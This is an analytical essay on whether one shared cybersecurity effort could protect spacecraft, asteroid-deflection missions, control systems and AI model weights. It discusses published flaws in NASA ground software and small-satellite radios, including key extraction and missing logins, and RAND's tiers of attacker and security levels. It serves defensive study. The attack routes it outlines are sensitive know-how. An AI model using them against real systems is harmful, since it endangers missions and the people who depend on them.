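# Cybersecurity for high-consequence technologies: one shared field or separate efforts?

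## The proposal and the terms it uses

Cybersecurity for high-consequence technologies means protecting systems that could cause harm on a national or global scale if an attacker stole them, took control of them or switched off their safeguards. These include spacecraft, nuclear weapons, the most capable AI models, DNA synthesis machines and some chemical plants. Each has its own specialists and rules. One proposal is to fund security work that would serve many of these technologies at once, including ones nobody has built yet.

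A brief version of the proposal closes Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a paper that Christian Ruhl wrote in late 2024. Founders Pledge is a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, and Ruhl was a senior researcher there, working on global catastrophic risks. He put a nearly identical text, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 December 2024. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or a comet.)

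Ruhl argues that asteroids make poor weapons, then considers in an appendix the risk that someone could hack a mission designed to push an asteroid off course. He doesn't recommend funding work on that risk now. He says donors could instead fund the security of other dangerous technologies, such as securing AI model weights and information security for nucleic acid synthesis (making DNA and RNA to order). He ends by suggesting a project on "cybersecurity for high-consequence systems" as "a threat-agnostic way to address a range of related problems".

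Ruhl gives little more detail than this, with no budget, no list of systems to cover and no account of what the project's staff would build. Ruhl mentions the idea once more in the body of the paper, under the slightly wider name "information security", in a list of things donors could fund. The list also includes arms-control fellowships, government placements for technologists and technology forecasting.

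Just before the proposal, Ruhl claims more modestly that work on AI weights or DNA synthesis may yield lessons for asteroid missions. A donor who accepts this can keep funding projects on single technologies and gain the lessons as a by-product. The proposed project needs a stronger justification because, from the start, it would not be tied to a single technology.

Ruhl prefers general work because there are many possible military futures and people are bad at predicting which technologies will matter. He doubts that "picking winners" is a good use of charitable money. His concern about forecasting is reasonable, but it only explains why a donor would want general protection.

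Whether such protection exists is a technical question. An arms-control expert who has worked on one weapon can plausibly move to the next, but it is less obvious that a safeguard designed for one weapon would work on another. On that point, Ruhl only hopes for useful lessons.

### A control system and the ways into it

A control system is the hardware, software and people that decide what a machine does and who may command it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). "Operational technology" means programmable equipment that senses or changes something physical.

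For example, a chemical reactor may have to stay below a certain temperature. An operator types the limit into a screen, which sends it over a network to a controller, a small industrial computer near the vessel. The controller compares the limit with a temperature reading from a sensor. If the reading is above the limit, the controller signals a motor to open the cooling valve. The temperature drops, the sensor sends a new reading, and the loop starts again. One cycle takes milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. Some plants also have a separate safety system that shuts the process down if conditions become dangerous.

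So the command runs from operator to screen to network to controller to valve, with the sensor reporting back. An attacker can get in at any of these places, and most of the incidents that NIST warns about belong to one of them:

- At the operator, an attacker can steal a password, trick the person, or be the person, in the case of an employee with a grudge. The commands that follow look entirely normal.
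- At the screen, the attacker can show false readings. NIST gives two purposes for this: hiding a change the attacker has already made, and provoking the operator into a harmful response.
- On the network, blocked or delayed messages leave the operator unable to see the process or steer it. Forged messages are worse.
- In the controller, the attacker can rewrite the program or move the temperature at which the alarm sounds.
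- At the sensor, a reading that is too low is enough. A controller with flawless software will then let the vessel overheat.
- In the safety system, sabotage may go unnoticed until the day the plant needs it.

Many field sites also have a maintenance connection that lets engineers diagnose and repair equipment from a distance. An intruder who gains access to it can bypass the operator. A spacecraft has much the same chain, with a radio link instead of the cable and a thruster instead of the valve.

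Older control systems had some protection because they ran on specialised hardware, used proprietary protocols and had no outside connections. Their owners have since moved to ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols, and NIST warns that this leaves the systems far less isolated. When many systems use the same components, a shared security project can protect more of them with one good defence, but a single flaw can also defeat many of them at once, which is called a common-mode failure. NIST also cautions that redundant equipment may not be enough against a malicious attack. An attacker who can defeat one controller can probably defeat its identical backup.

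### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort attacks by what the victim loses.

Confidentiality means keeping something secret. The US government's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information. Stealing a copy of a company's AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, causes such a loss.

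Integrity means that a thing stays unaltered and, if it is a machine, that it obeys only authorised commands. The federal definition can cover both, because it includes authenticity as well as protection against improper changes. An intruder who raises the reactor's temperature limit has broken integrity, whether by editing the stored number or by sending a command that appears to come from the operator.

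Availability means keeping a system working. The Committee on National Security Systems' glossary for US government agencies defines it as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". If a flood of junk traffic keeps the operator's shutdown command from reaching the controller, availability has failed, even though no information has leaked and nobody has altered the code.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability can conflict, and different owners rank them differently. According to NIST, the people who run control systems typically put integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, with safety above everything. For the owner of valuable model weights, a leak may be the worst outcome. "Disconnect when in doubt" is sound advice for an AI company that detects an intruder, because disconnecting its servers loses it some hours of business. A plant that responds to an intruder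 by disconnecting the controller of a running reactor may cause the accident it was trying to prevent.

### Stealing data and seizing a machine

Ruhl's examples involve different kinds of attack. In his asteroid scenarios, the attacker disables a spacecraft mission or takes it over, which is an attack on availability or integrity. Stealing AI weights is a theft of data. The thief doesn't need to control anything the company owns, because they can run the model on their own computers once they have the file. The company's copy keeps working and stays under its rightful operators' control.

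Control systems and model weights also differ in how much can be recovered after an attack. NIST treats incidents in control systems as inevitable and regards speed of recovery as a major mark of a good security programme. A plant can restore a controller's original program, but a company can't undo the copying of its weights, so nearly all the value of securing them lies in preventing the theft or catching it before the transfer finishes.

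DNA synthesis falls between the two. A firm may hold dangerous information that it must keep secret, and it may also check orders for hazardous sequences using software that an attacker would want to fool or bypass. The distinction is also imperfect for AI. An attacker might tamper with weights instead of copying them, and a model that operates machinery is part of a control system.

Still, the difference affects how widely the proposal can apply. Ruhl twice suggests that donors could fund a study like Securing Model Weights, a project at the research organisation RAND, for asteroid missions if the threat convinced them or the need arose. This would use a project about theft as the template for studying hijacking. The research method may transfer well, since researchers in either case have to work out who might attack, how they would get in and what would stop them, though the answers could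 be quite different.

### Two meanings of "threat-agnostic"

The word "threat" means something different in each of the fields Ruhl brings together. In arms control, a threat is often a weapon or a technology, such as an engineered virus or a diverted asteroid. In computer security, it is more often whoever or whatever might do the damage. NIST's list of threat sources includes hostile governments, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, natural disasters and human error.

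"Threat-agnostic" can mean regardless of which technology is attacked, or regardless of who attacks it. Ruhl means the first. He introduces the word directly after arguing that nobody can predict which military technologies will matter, and the projects he mentions in the appendix differ by technology. He is fairly definite about the attackers he has in mind, a terrorist group or rogue state with powerful cyber capabilities.

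*Threat-agnostic resilience* (Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues, 2025) uses "threat-agnostic" in a different sense, closer to indifference about the source of harm. It applies the term to critical infrastructure that can cope with whatever strikes it, and contrasts this with "hazard-specific" planning.

Confusing the technologies a project covers with the attacker it defends against would be expensive. Keeping out a lone amateur costs far less than keeping out a major state's intelligence service, so a project that has not chosen an attacker has no basis for setting its budget or judging when the work is finished. A project could cover every dangerous technology and still name one attacker as the standard to meet, and I would expect any workable version to do so.

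Ruhl uses "threat-agnostic security" to mean work to protect many dangerous technologies, including unforeseen ones, and "threat-specific security" to mean work on one technology and the particular ways it could cause harm.

### Some common protections

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. Data can still cross it, because the Committee on National Security Systems allows for transfers that a person makes by hand, and a memory stick can carry malicious software as easily as a legitimate update. A data diode is a less drastic measure that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A plant can use one to report temperatures to head office, and nobody there, including an intruder, can send anything back through it.

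Dual authorisation is a rule that two people must approve a critical action. NIST, in wording reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, presents it mainly as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty so that two colleagues have less opportunity to conspire. NIST also tells organisations to weigh the risk of such a rule where safety calls for an immediate response. Requiring a second approval before someone exports a file adds protection with little inconvenience, but the same requirement is a hazard if a vessel is overheating and the second person is unavailable.

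Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification. The proof covers only the requirements in the specification. If the engineers forgot to require that the alarm threshold stay fixed, the proof can be correct even though the threshold can be changed.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Designers try to keep it small, because people can check ten thousand lines of code far more thoroughly than ten million.

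### Whether protection carries over

NIST's guidance gives some early evidence on how much security work can be shared across technologies. Its guide to control systems is already general in one respect, since operational technology exists in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, from dams to nuclear reactors. NIST adapted the guide's recommended measures from its broad catalogue of security controls for information systems. Many of those controls apply to control systems as written, others need reinterpretation or additions, and some may not suit a given environment at all.

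The adaptation also has to be kept up to date. In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced another revision of the guide, partly to include lessons learned since the last one.

This is decent evidence that general security advice can carry over from offices to factories with some specialist editing. It is weaker evidence for Ruhl's project, because NIST's experts judged which measures ought to apply, not how many attacks those measures stop. Most of the systems they had in mind are also very different from nuclear weapons or frontier AI.

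The transfer rate is the share of a general measure's benefit that remains when someone applies it in a particular domain. Suppose a measure could prevent eight out of ten break-ins under the conditions its designers assumed, but prevents four out of ten at a DNA synthesis company. Its transfer rate there is one half. At a missile base, the rate might be near zero because the base already has something better or because the measure interferes with an urgent command. There is no reason to expect air gaps, proofs and two-person rules to have the same transfer rate, so we have to use the cases to determine how much of each measure's protection carries over from one technology to another.

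## Spacecraft command and asteroid deflection

Ruhl's proposal began with a worry about asteroids, so spacecraft are the obvious first case. They are also hard to protect because nobody can reach them to shut them off by hand.

### Deflecting and aiming

The astronomer Carl Sagan did much to popularise the fear that a defence against asteroids could become a weapon. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto one. They conceded that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting it, but denied that it takes orders of magnitude more effort. With two colleagues, they calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070.

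They put the odds of an impact that would wreck civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. Nobody knew the chance that a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician would misuse a deflection system, but they thought it was probably much higher. A system that arrived too early might therefore add more danger than it removed, so they advised waiting until astronomers found a threatening object.

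Founders Pledge published Ruhl's reply thirty years later. He points out that a defender can send the asteroid anywhere except Earth, which may take only a simple push. An attacker has to hit Earth, which requires precise tracking and a way to correct the course. The attacker must also wait months for the asteroid to arrive, while defenders try to push it away again. Ruhl adds that any group able to move a large asteroid could build cheaper weapons of mass destruction.

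Aiming is much harder, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a spacecraft nudges an asteroid forward along its orbit, adding 1 centimetre per second to its speed. The extra speed moves the asteroid into a slightly larger orbit that takes longer to complete. After ten years, the asteroid is about 9,500 km behind where it would have been, not the 3,200 km ahead that you would get by multiplying the added speed by the time.

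For a nearly circular orbit, a speed change Δv on top of an orbital speed v enlarges the orbit by a fraction 2Δv/v. The time to go round grows as the 3/2 power of the orbit's size (Kepler's third law), so each circuit takes longer by a fraction 3Δv/v. Over a lead time t the asteroid falls behind schedule by 3Δv × t/v. Multiplying that delay by the speed v gives the distance:

shift along the orbit ≈ 3 × speed change × lead time

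A push of 1 cm/s ten years before impact moves an asteroid's arrival point by roughly 9,500 km, or 1.5 times the Earth's radius. That is about enough to make an asteroid heading for the Earth's centre miss. The figure is rough because the Earth's gravity pulls passing objects inwards, especially slow ones, and only the part of the shift that is sideways to the asteroid's line of approach helps.

A defender can deal with this uncertainty by pushing the asteroid harder. If changing its speed by 1 cm/s would make it just miss the Earth, a change of 2 or 5 cm/s would make it miss by more, and pushing it backwards works as well as pushing it forwards.

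An attacker who wanted to steer an asteroid into the Earth would have to control the push precisely. Suppose an asteroid would otherwise miss by 400,000 km, slightly more than the distance to the Moon. To make it hit the Earth ten years later, the attacker would have to change its velocity by about 42 cm/s. An error of 0.7 cm/s would shift its path by more than the Earth's radius, so the push must be accurate to within about 1.6 per cent. Hitting a chosen region 500 km across would require an error below about 0.06 per cent, and the asteroid would have to arrive at the right time of day because the Earth turns.

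For an asteroid that would already pass within 50,000 km of Earth, the necessary push falls to about 5 cm/s and the attacker can be wrong by 13 per cent. Sagan and Ostro's claim about effort is fair for such asteroids, so their frequency matters. Among the hundred or so known asteroids about a kilometre across, Sagan and Ostro expected only one per century to pass close enough to be usable. They thought there were about 2,000 in all, which by simple scaling gives one every five years. Astronomers have since found most of the large ones, so a would-be attacker has more to choose from, but observers also know of more to watch.

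A deflection system's usefulness to an attacker also depends on its design. Sagan and Ostro thought the only prudent method was to "herd" an asteroid with a series of explosions, measuring its orbit after each one, because nobody can know beforehand exactly how it will respond. A system that can do this has much of what an attacker needs to aim an asteroid. NASA's DART mission, which successfully tested deflection in 2022, was far less adaptable because it crashed a single spacecraft into its target and had no second push to correct the first.

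Planners can make a deflection system less useful to a hijacker by limiting its manoeuvrability, a safeguard that has little to do with computers. Ruhl includes a ban on highly manoeuvrable deflection technology in his list of possible international agreements. A general cybersecurity project would be unlikely to suggest such a limit, because the idea comes from knowing how asteroids move.

### Two attacks on a deflection mission

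Ruhl considers two ways in which a group with strong hacking skills might exploit a deflection mission.

In one scenario, a large object really is on course to hit Earth, and a civilian space agency launches a mission to push it away. A doomsday cult disables the mission, so the object stays on course until the cult gets what it wants or the object hits.

In the other scenario, an agency is testing its technology on an asteroid that poses no danger, and a group takes over the test to send the asteroid towards the Earth. Ruhl points out that the group would face the aiming problem, since equipment that can nudge an asteroid off one path can't necessarily put it on another. The agency can make the attack even harder by choosing its target well. DART, for example, hit a small moon of a larger asteroid and mainly changed the moon's orbit around that asteroid.

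Sabotaging a real deflection mission requires no aiming, because the asteroid is already on course to hit Earth and the attacker only has to stop a spacecraft from working. Sabotage takes less skill than hijacking and could do far more harm, but it is possible only on the very rare occasions when such a mission is under way.

That rarity is one of Ruhl's reasons for not funding this work now. He also thinks the scenarios are very specific, and that donors could step in once someone organised a large deflection effort. He suggests they could then fund, for example, a study like RAND's on AI model weights, possibly with support from the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which saves money for later opportunities.

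How safe it is to wait depends on the warning time and on how late a mission team can still make good security decisions. Sagan and Ostro expected many decades of warning for asteroids, though only a few months for comets arriving from beyond the planets. In one recent asteroid case, the warning was only eight years. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) recounts that astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and at first gave it a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later observations ruled out the impact. The asteroid was also small, a threat to a city but not to civilisation, and surveys should usually find much larger asteroids earlier.

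Engineers would have had to design, build, launch and fly a spacecraft in that time. If this had taken five years, three would have remained for the push to take effect. By the same formula, the push would then have had to be more than three times as strong as one made ten years ahead. A security review that held up the launch would use up some of the lead time, and managers would be under great pressure to cut the review short.

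Security decisions also come early in a project. US federal agencies follow a NIST procedure in which they categorise a system by risk and select its protections before they build them in, assess them and authorise the system to operate. On a spacecraft, many of those choices are built into the hardware. If engineers pick a radio that can't check the origin of its own software, nobody can replace it after launch. A donor who waited for a mission to be announced before commissioning a study could easily miss the period when the advice was most useful.

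None of this shows that a donor should pay for asteroid security today. A government facing a real impact would hardly be short of money, and studying a spacecraft that nobody has designed would involve a lot of guesswork. But a hurried mission would use many off-the-shelf parts, including software for sending commands and perhaps the radios. Other missions already use these parts, and researchers have recently found serious flaws in several of them.

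### From the console to the antenna

Suppose an operator wants a spacecraft to fire a thruster for ten seconds. The command passes through similar stages from mission to mission, though missions use different products to carry it, and few would use all the products discussed here.

The operator enters the command at a console, which may be a page in a web browser. The console puts it on a command bus, a channel that carries commands between programs on the ground. Other software converts the command to the format the spacecraft uses. If the mission uses authentication on its radio link, the ground system computes a short tag from the command and a secret key, and attaches the tag to the command. An antenna station transmits the result. On the spacecraft, the radio or a computer behind it repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the command if the tags don't match.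 Otherwise, the onboard computer passes the command to the thruster.

There should be at least two checks, one on the person at the console and one on the message at the spacecraft, because neither can replace the other. A correct authentication tag proves only that the command came from equipment with access to the key, not that an authorised person asked for it. If an intruder can use the console, the ground system will attach a valid tag to the intruder's command and the spacecraft will accept it.

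One such console is AIT-GUI, the browser interface for the AMMOS Instrument Toolkit, an open-source package from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for building mission ground systems. In 2026 the security firm Cycode reported in *When the NASA Ground Station Has No Lock on the Door* that one of its researchers, using AI-assisted code analysis, had found that the console passed commands to the command bus without asking for a login. It also accepted connections from the whole reachable network, even if its owner had set it to accept them only from the same computer. A firewall was not a complete defence, because a malicious web page open in an operator's browser could send commands from inside the firewall.

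Security specialists rate flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 9.0 or higher is critical. Cycode gave the console's flaws a combined 9.4. *CVE-2026-60112* (2026), a separate public entry for the missing login from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists scores of 9.3 and 9.8 under two versions of the scoring system. These scores reflect how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage it could do to a typical installation, but not the value of any spacecraft the console controls.

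Sources disagree about which version completely fixed JPL's console. INCIBE lists only versions before 2.5.1 as affected, while Cycode considers 2.5.1 vulnerable and 2.5.2 fixed. NASA agrees with Cycode about 2.5.2, saying in a statement to Fadelli (2026), in *NASA Ground-Control Software Flaw Could Allow Unauthorized Spacecraft Commands*, that it had "fully addressed this issue in version 2.5.2".

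But *NASA Software AIT-GUI Allowed Spacecraft Commands Without any Login*, an article on the site it-daily, cites a review of the source code by The Hacker News, a security news outlet. The reviewers found that version 2.5.2 accepts connections only at the address its owner has chosen and blocks commands from other websites, but still gives a valid session to anyone who can connect, without checking who they are. If they are right, JPL has made the console much harder to reach but still hasn't added a login. NASA's statement doesn't address the missing login.

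According to the same article, the newest version in the public repository Python users normally install such packages from was 2.4.1, from July 2023. Someone who installed the console in the usual way would not have received the fix. Neither Cycode nor Fadelli reports an actual attack, and nobody has named a mission that was exposed.

The toolkit had a similar flaw one step further along, in a companion program that connects it to the Deep Space Network, the large antennas NASA uses to reach distant spacecraft. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-60113* (2026), versions before 2.2.2 let anyone on the network start or stop antenna sessions, read incoming data and insert transmissions into an active link, again without logging in. INCIBE gives this flaw the same two scores, 9.3 and 9.8. If a mission attaches its tags before this stage, the spacecraft would reject a forged transmission that lacked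 one, although it would still accept a false command from the console. Tags would not prevent a saboteur from stopping an antenna session, which might be enough to cause the intended harm.

A third product, fprime-gds, is the ground software for F Prime, a JPL flight-software framework popular with small missions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72577* (2026) describes a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.8 in versions up to 3.4.3, whose web interface had no authentication. An outsider who could reach the interface could run programs on the ground computer and send commands to a connected spacecraft.

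All three flaws are cases of missing authentication for a critical function, a standard category that isn't specific to space, and anyone who builds websites for a bank would know the remedy. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for CubeSat Missions* (2026) suggests that such gaps arise, at least for small satellites, because operators often assume that every user is benign. Ordinary security work should therefore transfer well to the ground half of a mission. A general project could mostly offer well-known practices here, but somebody still has to apply them.

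The flaw in CryptoLib is less serious, though it received more dramatic coverage. CryptoLib is NASA's open-source software for encrypting and authenticating traffic between the ground and spacecraft. AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* reports a flaw in the code that logs CryptoLib in to a key-management service. Someone who could alter certain login settings could run their own commands on the computer. A JPL developer introduced the flaw in September 2022 while adding a login feature, and it remained through three years of reviews and a reorganisation of the code. AISLE, whose product searches code automatically, reported it on 19 September 2025. The maintainer proposed a fix the same day, and the corrected version and a public warning were out four days later.

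The flaw's score of 7.3 makes it high severity, not critical as AISLE's article says. To exploit it, an attacker needs an account on the machine or some earlier break-in, enough privileges to change the settings, and an action by another user. Space.com's headline, *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew*, overstated the risk. An intruder who already had access to certain ground computers could have used the flaw to get further, but AISLE knew of no case where anyone had.

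### The radio on board

The spacecraft often does its own check on a command in its radio module, which on small satellites is increasingly a standard product. Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) describe *SatBleed* as the first in-depth security evaluation of such modules. They chose three from different suppliers: the NanoCom AX100 from GomSpace, the UHF II from Endurosat and the open-source SatNOGS-COMMS from the Libre Space Foundation. Each had to be available to private buyers, be relevant to the market, be always listening and have some feature for keeping out unauthorised commands.

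The researchers list fourteen weaknesses across the three radios, including two that they couldn't confirm were exploitable. The AX100 and SatNOGS-COMMS both use authentication tags that may be too short. An eavesdropper could record a valid AX100 settings command and send it again later. SatNOGS-COMMS relies on a secret that stays the same from one command to the next, so an attacker needs to overhear it only once. The UHF II accepts new software without checking who made it. None of the three designs properly separates the data passing through the radio from instructions that change the radio itself.

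The flaw that gives the study its name is in GomSpace's equipment. The company sells essentially the same module for satellites and ground stations. The satellite's module must respond to over-the-air requests about its settings, because operators may need this to rescue a faulty radio. The ground station's module also responds to such requests, although this is unnecessary. An attacker who imitates the satellite can therefore get the key that authenticates commands from the ground station and use it to produce commands that the satellite will accept as genuine.

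To find out how many missions this affects, Planta and colleagues used SatNOGS, a network of over 400 ground stations that publishes the signals it picks up. They identified 64 active missions that appeared to use the AX100 and judged 28 of them plausibly vulnerable. Of those 28, 12 sent routine status signals without the protection that would block the attack, and the other 16 often switched it on and off. Other missions that have used the module include a maritime surveillance project and a military-funded test of missile launch detection.

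The team calls its count of 28 exposed missions a lower bound because it left out missions whose encrypted or compressed signals it couldn't classify. That is only partly convincing, because the count also assumes that operators use GomSpace's ground equipment with software like the version the team tested. The count would be lower if many of them don't. The team confirmed the flaw on real hardware but sensibly did not try it on anyone's satellite, so the number of exposed missions remains an inference.

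The effort and risk of an attack might deter a hobbyist, but probably not a state. A satellite in low orbit is in view for only minutes at a time, a few times a day, and the attacker needs a suitable antenna and must correct for the signal's changing frequency. Transmitting for long periods could also reveal the attacker's position.

These results can't be applied directly to an asteroid mission, because the study covers cheap modules for small satellites near the Earth, and a deflection spacecraft would probably carry a more specialised radio. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the specialised radios are better. Planta and colleagues suspect that nobody has published an evaluation of them because information about them is so sensitive.

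The study clearly shows how a common-mode failure could arise. An attacker can buy an AX100, take it apart at leisure and use what they learn against dozens of satellites. Planta and colleagues speculate that a program could spread from one satellite to the next through compatible radios. Improving the module would protect every satellite launched with it afterwards, but would do much less for those already in orbit.

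### Repairs in orbit

On the ground, the standard response to a flaw is to install a corrected version quickly, and CryptoLib's maintainers released one within days. Operators rarely install fixes this quickly on hardware in space, and a better security team would not remove the obstacles.

The radio link is one obstacle to updating a spacecraft's software. Operators can send commands only during a few short passes a day, often at a low data rate, so large updates are slow to send. The main fear, however, is a bad update. If an update breaks an office computer, a technician can reinstall the software. If it disables a satellite's radio, the operator has no way to send a repair. The satellite may then be unable to control its temperature or orbit, so a minor software error can end the mission.

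Engineers include ways to regain control of a spacecraft after a failure, such as diagnostic access or a command that clears the settings, but these can also help an attacker take control. NIST warned that backup equipment may not stop a deliberate attacker. None of the three modules that Planta and colleagues tested had a fallback that could withstand such an attacker, and only SatNOGS-COMMS checked at start-up that its software was genuine.

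The dilemma would be acute for an asteroid mission. Suppose a fault damages the spacecraft's copy of the key a month before it reaches the asteroid. If the spacecraft accepts only commands made with the key, it would reject every command from its own operators, and the asteroid would hit. A design that let the operators in without the key might also let others in. Planta and colleagues suggest a timer that switches off a security feature in a controlled way after the operators have been out of contact for too long. That is a reasonable compromise for a research satellite, but on a deflection mission, an attacker who could jam the link for long enough might use the timer to remove the protection.

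Some of their other suggestions fit a deflection mission better. The part of the spacecraft that carries out a command could check the command's tag itself, so the thruster controller would not depend on the radio's check. A thruster command could be valid only once, or only within a certain period, so that a recording of it would be useless later. They also want methods that can guarantee what an update will and won't change before anyone sends it. These measures would mostly have to be designed in before launch, which is another reason to doubt that security can wait until a mission is well under way.

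The usual advice to patch quickly therefore works poorly for spacecraft already in orbit, but well for the consoles that command them. Better components help future missions only if the engineers choose them in time.

### NASA and its auditors

NASA would be a likely builder of any deflection mission, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked at how NASA handles these decisions. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) examined two major projects and two systems within each. NASA had 36 major projects at the time and planned to spend about $80 billion on them over their lifetimes. The sample is too small to represent the rest, and GAO doesn't claim that it does.

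GAO found that NASA had carried out every step of its risk-management procedure at least in part, but that important gaps remained. NASA had no approved assessment of cyber risks across the whole agency, and the four systems had no documented strategies for continuous monitoring. GAO also told NASA to make sure that each system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability matched its actual risk, and to set more realistic dates for fixing known weaknesses in critical protections. These findings concern procedures and records, and GAO did not show that anyone could break into a spacecraft.

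NASA accepted seven of the sixteen recommendations, partly accepted four and rejected five. It objected mainly to the agency-wide assessment. NASA said it already had a dashboard that collects risks and displays them almost in real time, and that this replaced a static document. The point is partly fair, because a written assessment can be out of date within months. GAO replied that, as of May 2026, NASA had not provided evidence that the dashboard combined the information well enough to serve as an agency-wide assessment.

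The disagreement was still unresolved in August, when GAO again asked for the assessment in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). NASA had carried out none of the three recommendations GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier, which covered this and other subjects, and GAO had added a fourth.

The missing assessment matters especially for shared components. A dashboard of each system's faults can help the people who run that system, but someone also has to notice that several missions depend on the same console or radio, and decide which shared parts to repair first. If NASA began a deflection mission now, its engineers would have no approved agency-wide assessment of which shared parts to worry about.

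## AI model weights

Stealing an AI model means getting a very large file out of the owner's systems, whereas hijacking a spacecraft means getting a short command in. The owner can do almost nothing after the theft. It can't cancel the model as it would a stolen password, and it can't monitor, restrict or switch off a copy running on someone else's computers.

Stealing a model's weights also saves the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study Ruhl wanted to use as a template, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief can use a model without the research, training data and computing power needed to build one. The thief needs the weights, enough computers to run them, and the model's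 architecture (its basic structure), which the weights may reveal. RAND counted at least one earlier leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

Keeping the weights secret is therefore the main goal. RAND accepted that tampering and shutdowns matter too, but its study covers only secrecy. It also excludes models whose developers publish the weights, since there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download.

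Model weights are easier to defend because they are so large. They take up terabytes, and few employees ever need to read all of them. Unlike a model's architecture, they are too large for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Some are simple, such as guessing a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, picking up a computer's stray radio signals and seizing the building with troops. Most have known precedents, though for a few the researchers relied on experts who said secret operations had used them. Strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, because a thief can choose which method to use.

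The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. With the experts' help, they rated how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table shows the ratings for three routes.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Zero-days at scale | Bribing staff | Reaching an air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
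| 2. Opportunistic professional | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5. Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker hasn't yet found or fixed, so no update can fix it yet. "Zero-days at scale" means a steady supply of them. RAND rates getting such a supply as barely feasible for an amateur or a lone professional, slightly more feasible for a crime syndicate, and well within reach of a major state. It assigns the defence against each route of attack to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1. For zero-days at scale that is the third level, so a company that wants to stop criminals already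 has to assume that an intruder may know of flaws nobody else does. Installing updates promptly, the remedy for the flaws in NASA's ground software, doesn't help against zero-days.

A rating describes one operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. The ratings for states are also the least certain. The experts agreed much more about the first three classes than about the last two, and several said that most of the serious state operations they knew of had never become public.

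Each security level describes a system that can probably stop the matching class of attacker. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and outsiders test the defences. SL3 is the first level meant to stop an insider, so fewer people can touch the weights, and those who can must use software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the company stops trusting software at the most critical points and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving customers, and their protection is equivalent to what the US government gives its most closely held intelligence.

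The number of independent layers of security also doubles at each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of beating each of eight independent layers, the chance of beating them all would be 1 in 256. If all eight depended on the same chip and the chip had a flaw, the chance could be close to 1 in 2. The protection from added layers therefore depends heavily on their independence, which is hard to check.

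SL5 also puts security well ahead of availability. RAND's example is a rule against connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Such a rule could be dangerous at a chemical plant or on a deflection mission, which is one reason to be careful about applying SL5 to other technologies.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over some details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply over what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But they overwhelmingly agreed on the value of sound basic infrastructure and of confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them. RAND's definition of SL5 is cautious, asking only for a plausible case that the system would stop most of the attacks to which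 the most capable states give top priority. Even so, RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

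They assume RAND's top class of attacker, the equivalent of about 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. They also assume the company is close to automating its own AI research. It gains more from using its best model for research than from selling it as a product, which makes it easier to cut the model off from the internet.

An attacker starting from outside would have to cross an air gap, perhaps with an infected memory stick, because the company's SL5 network has no external connections. The network can join several data centres and offices, all of which must follow rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. These sites have no wireless devices, have windows only where safety codes require them, and are shielded to keep radio signals in.

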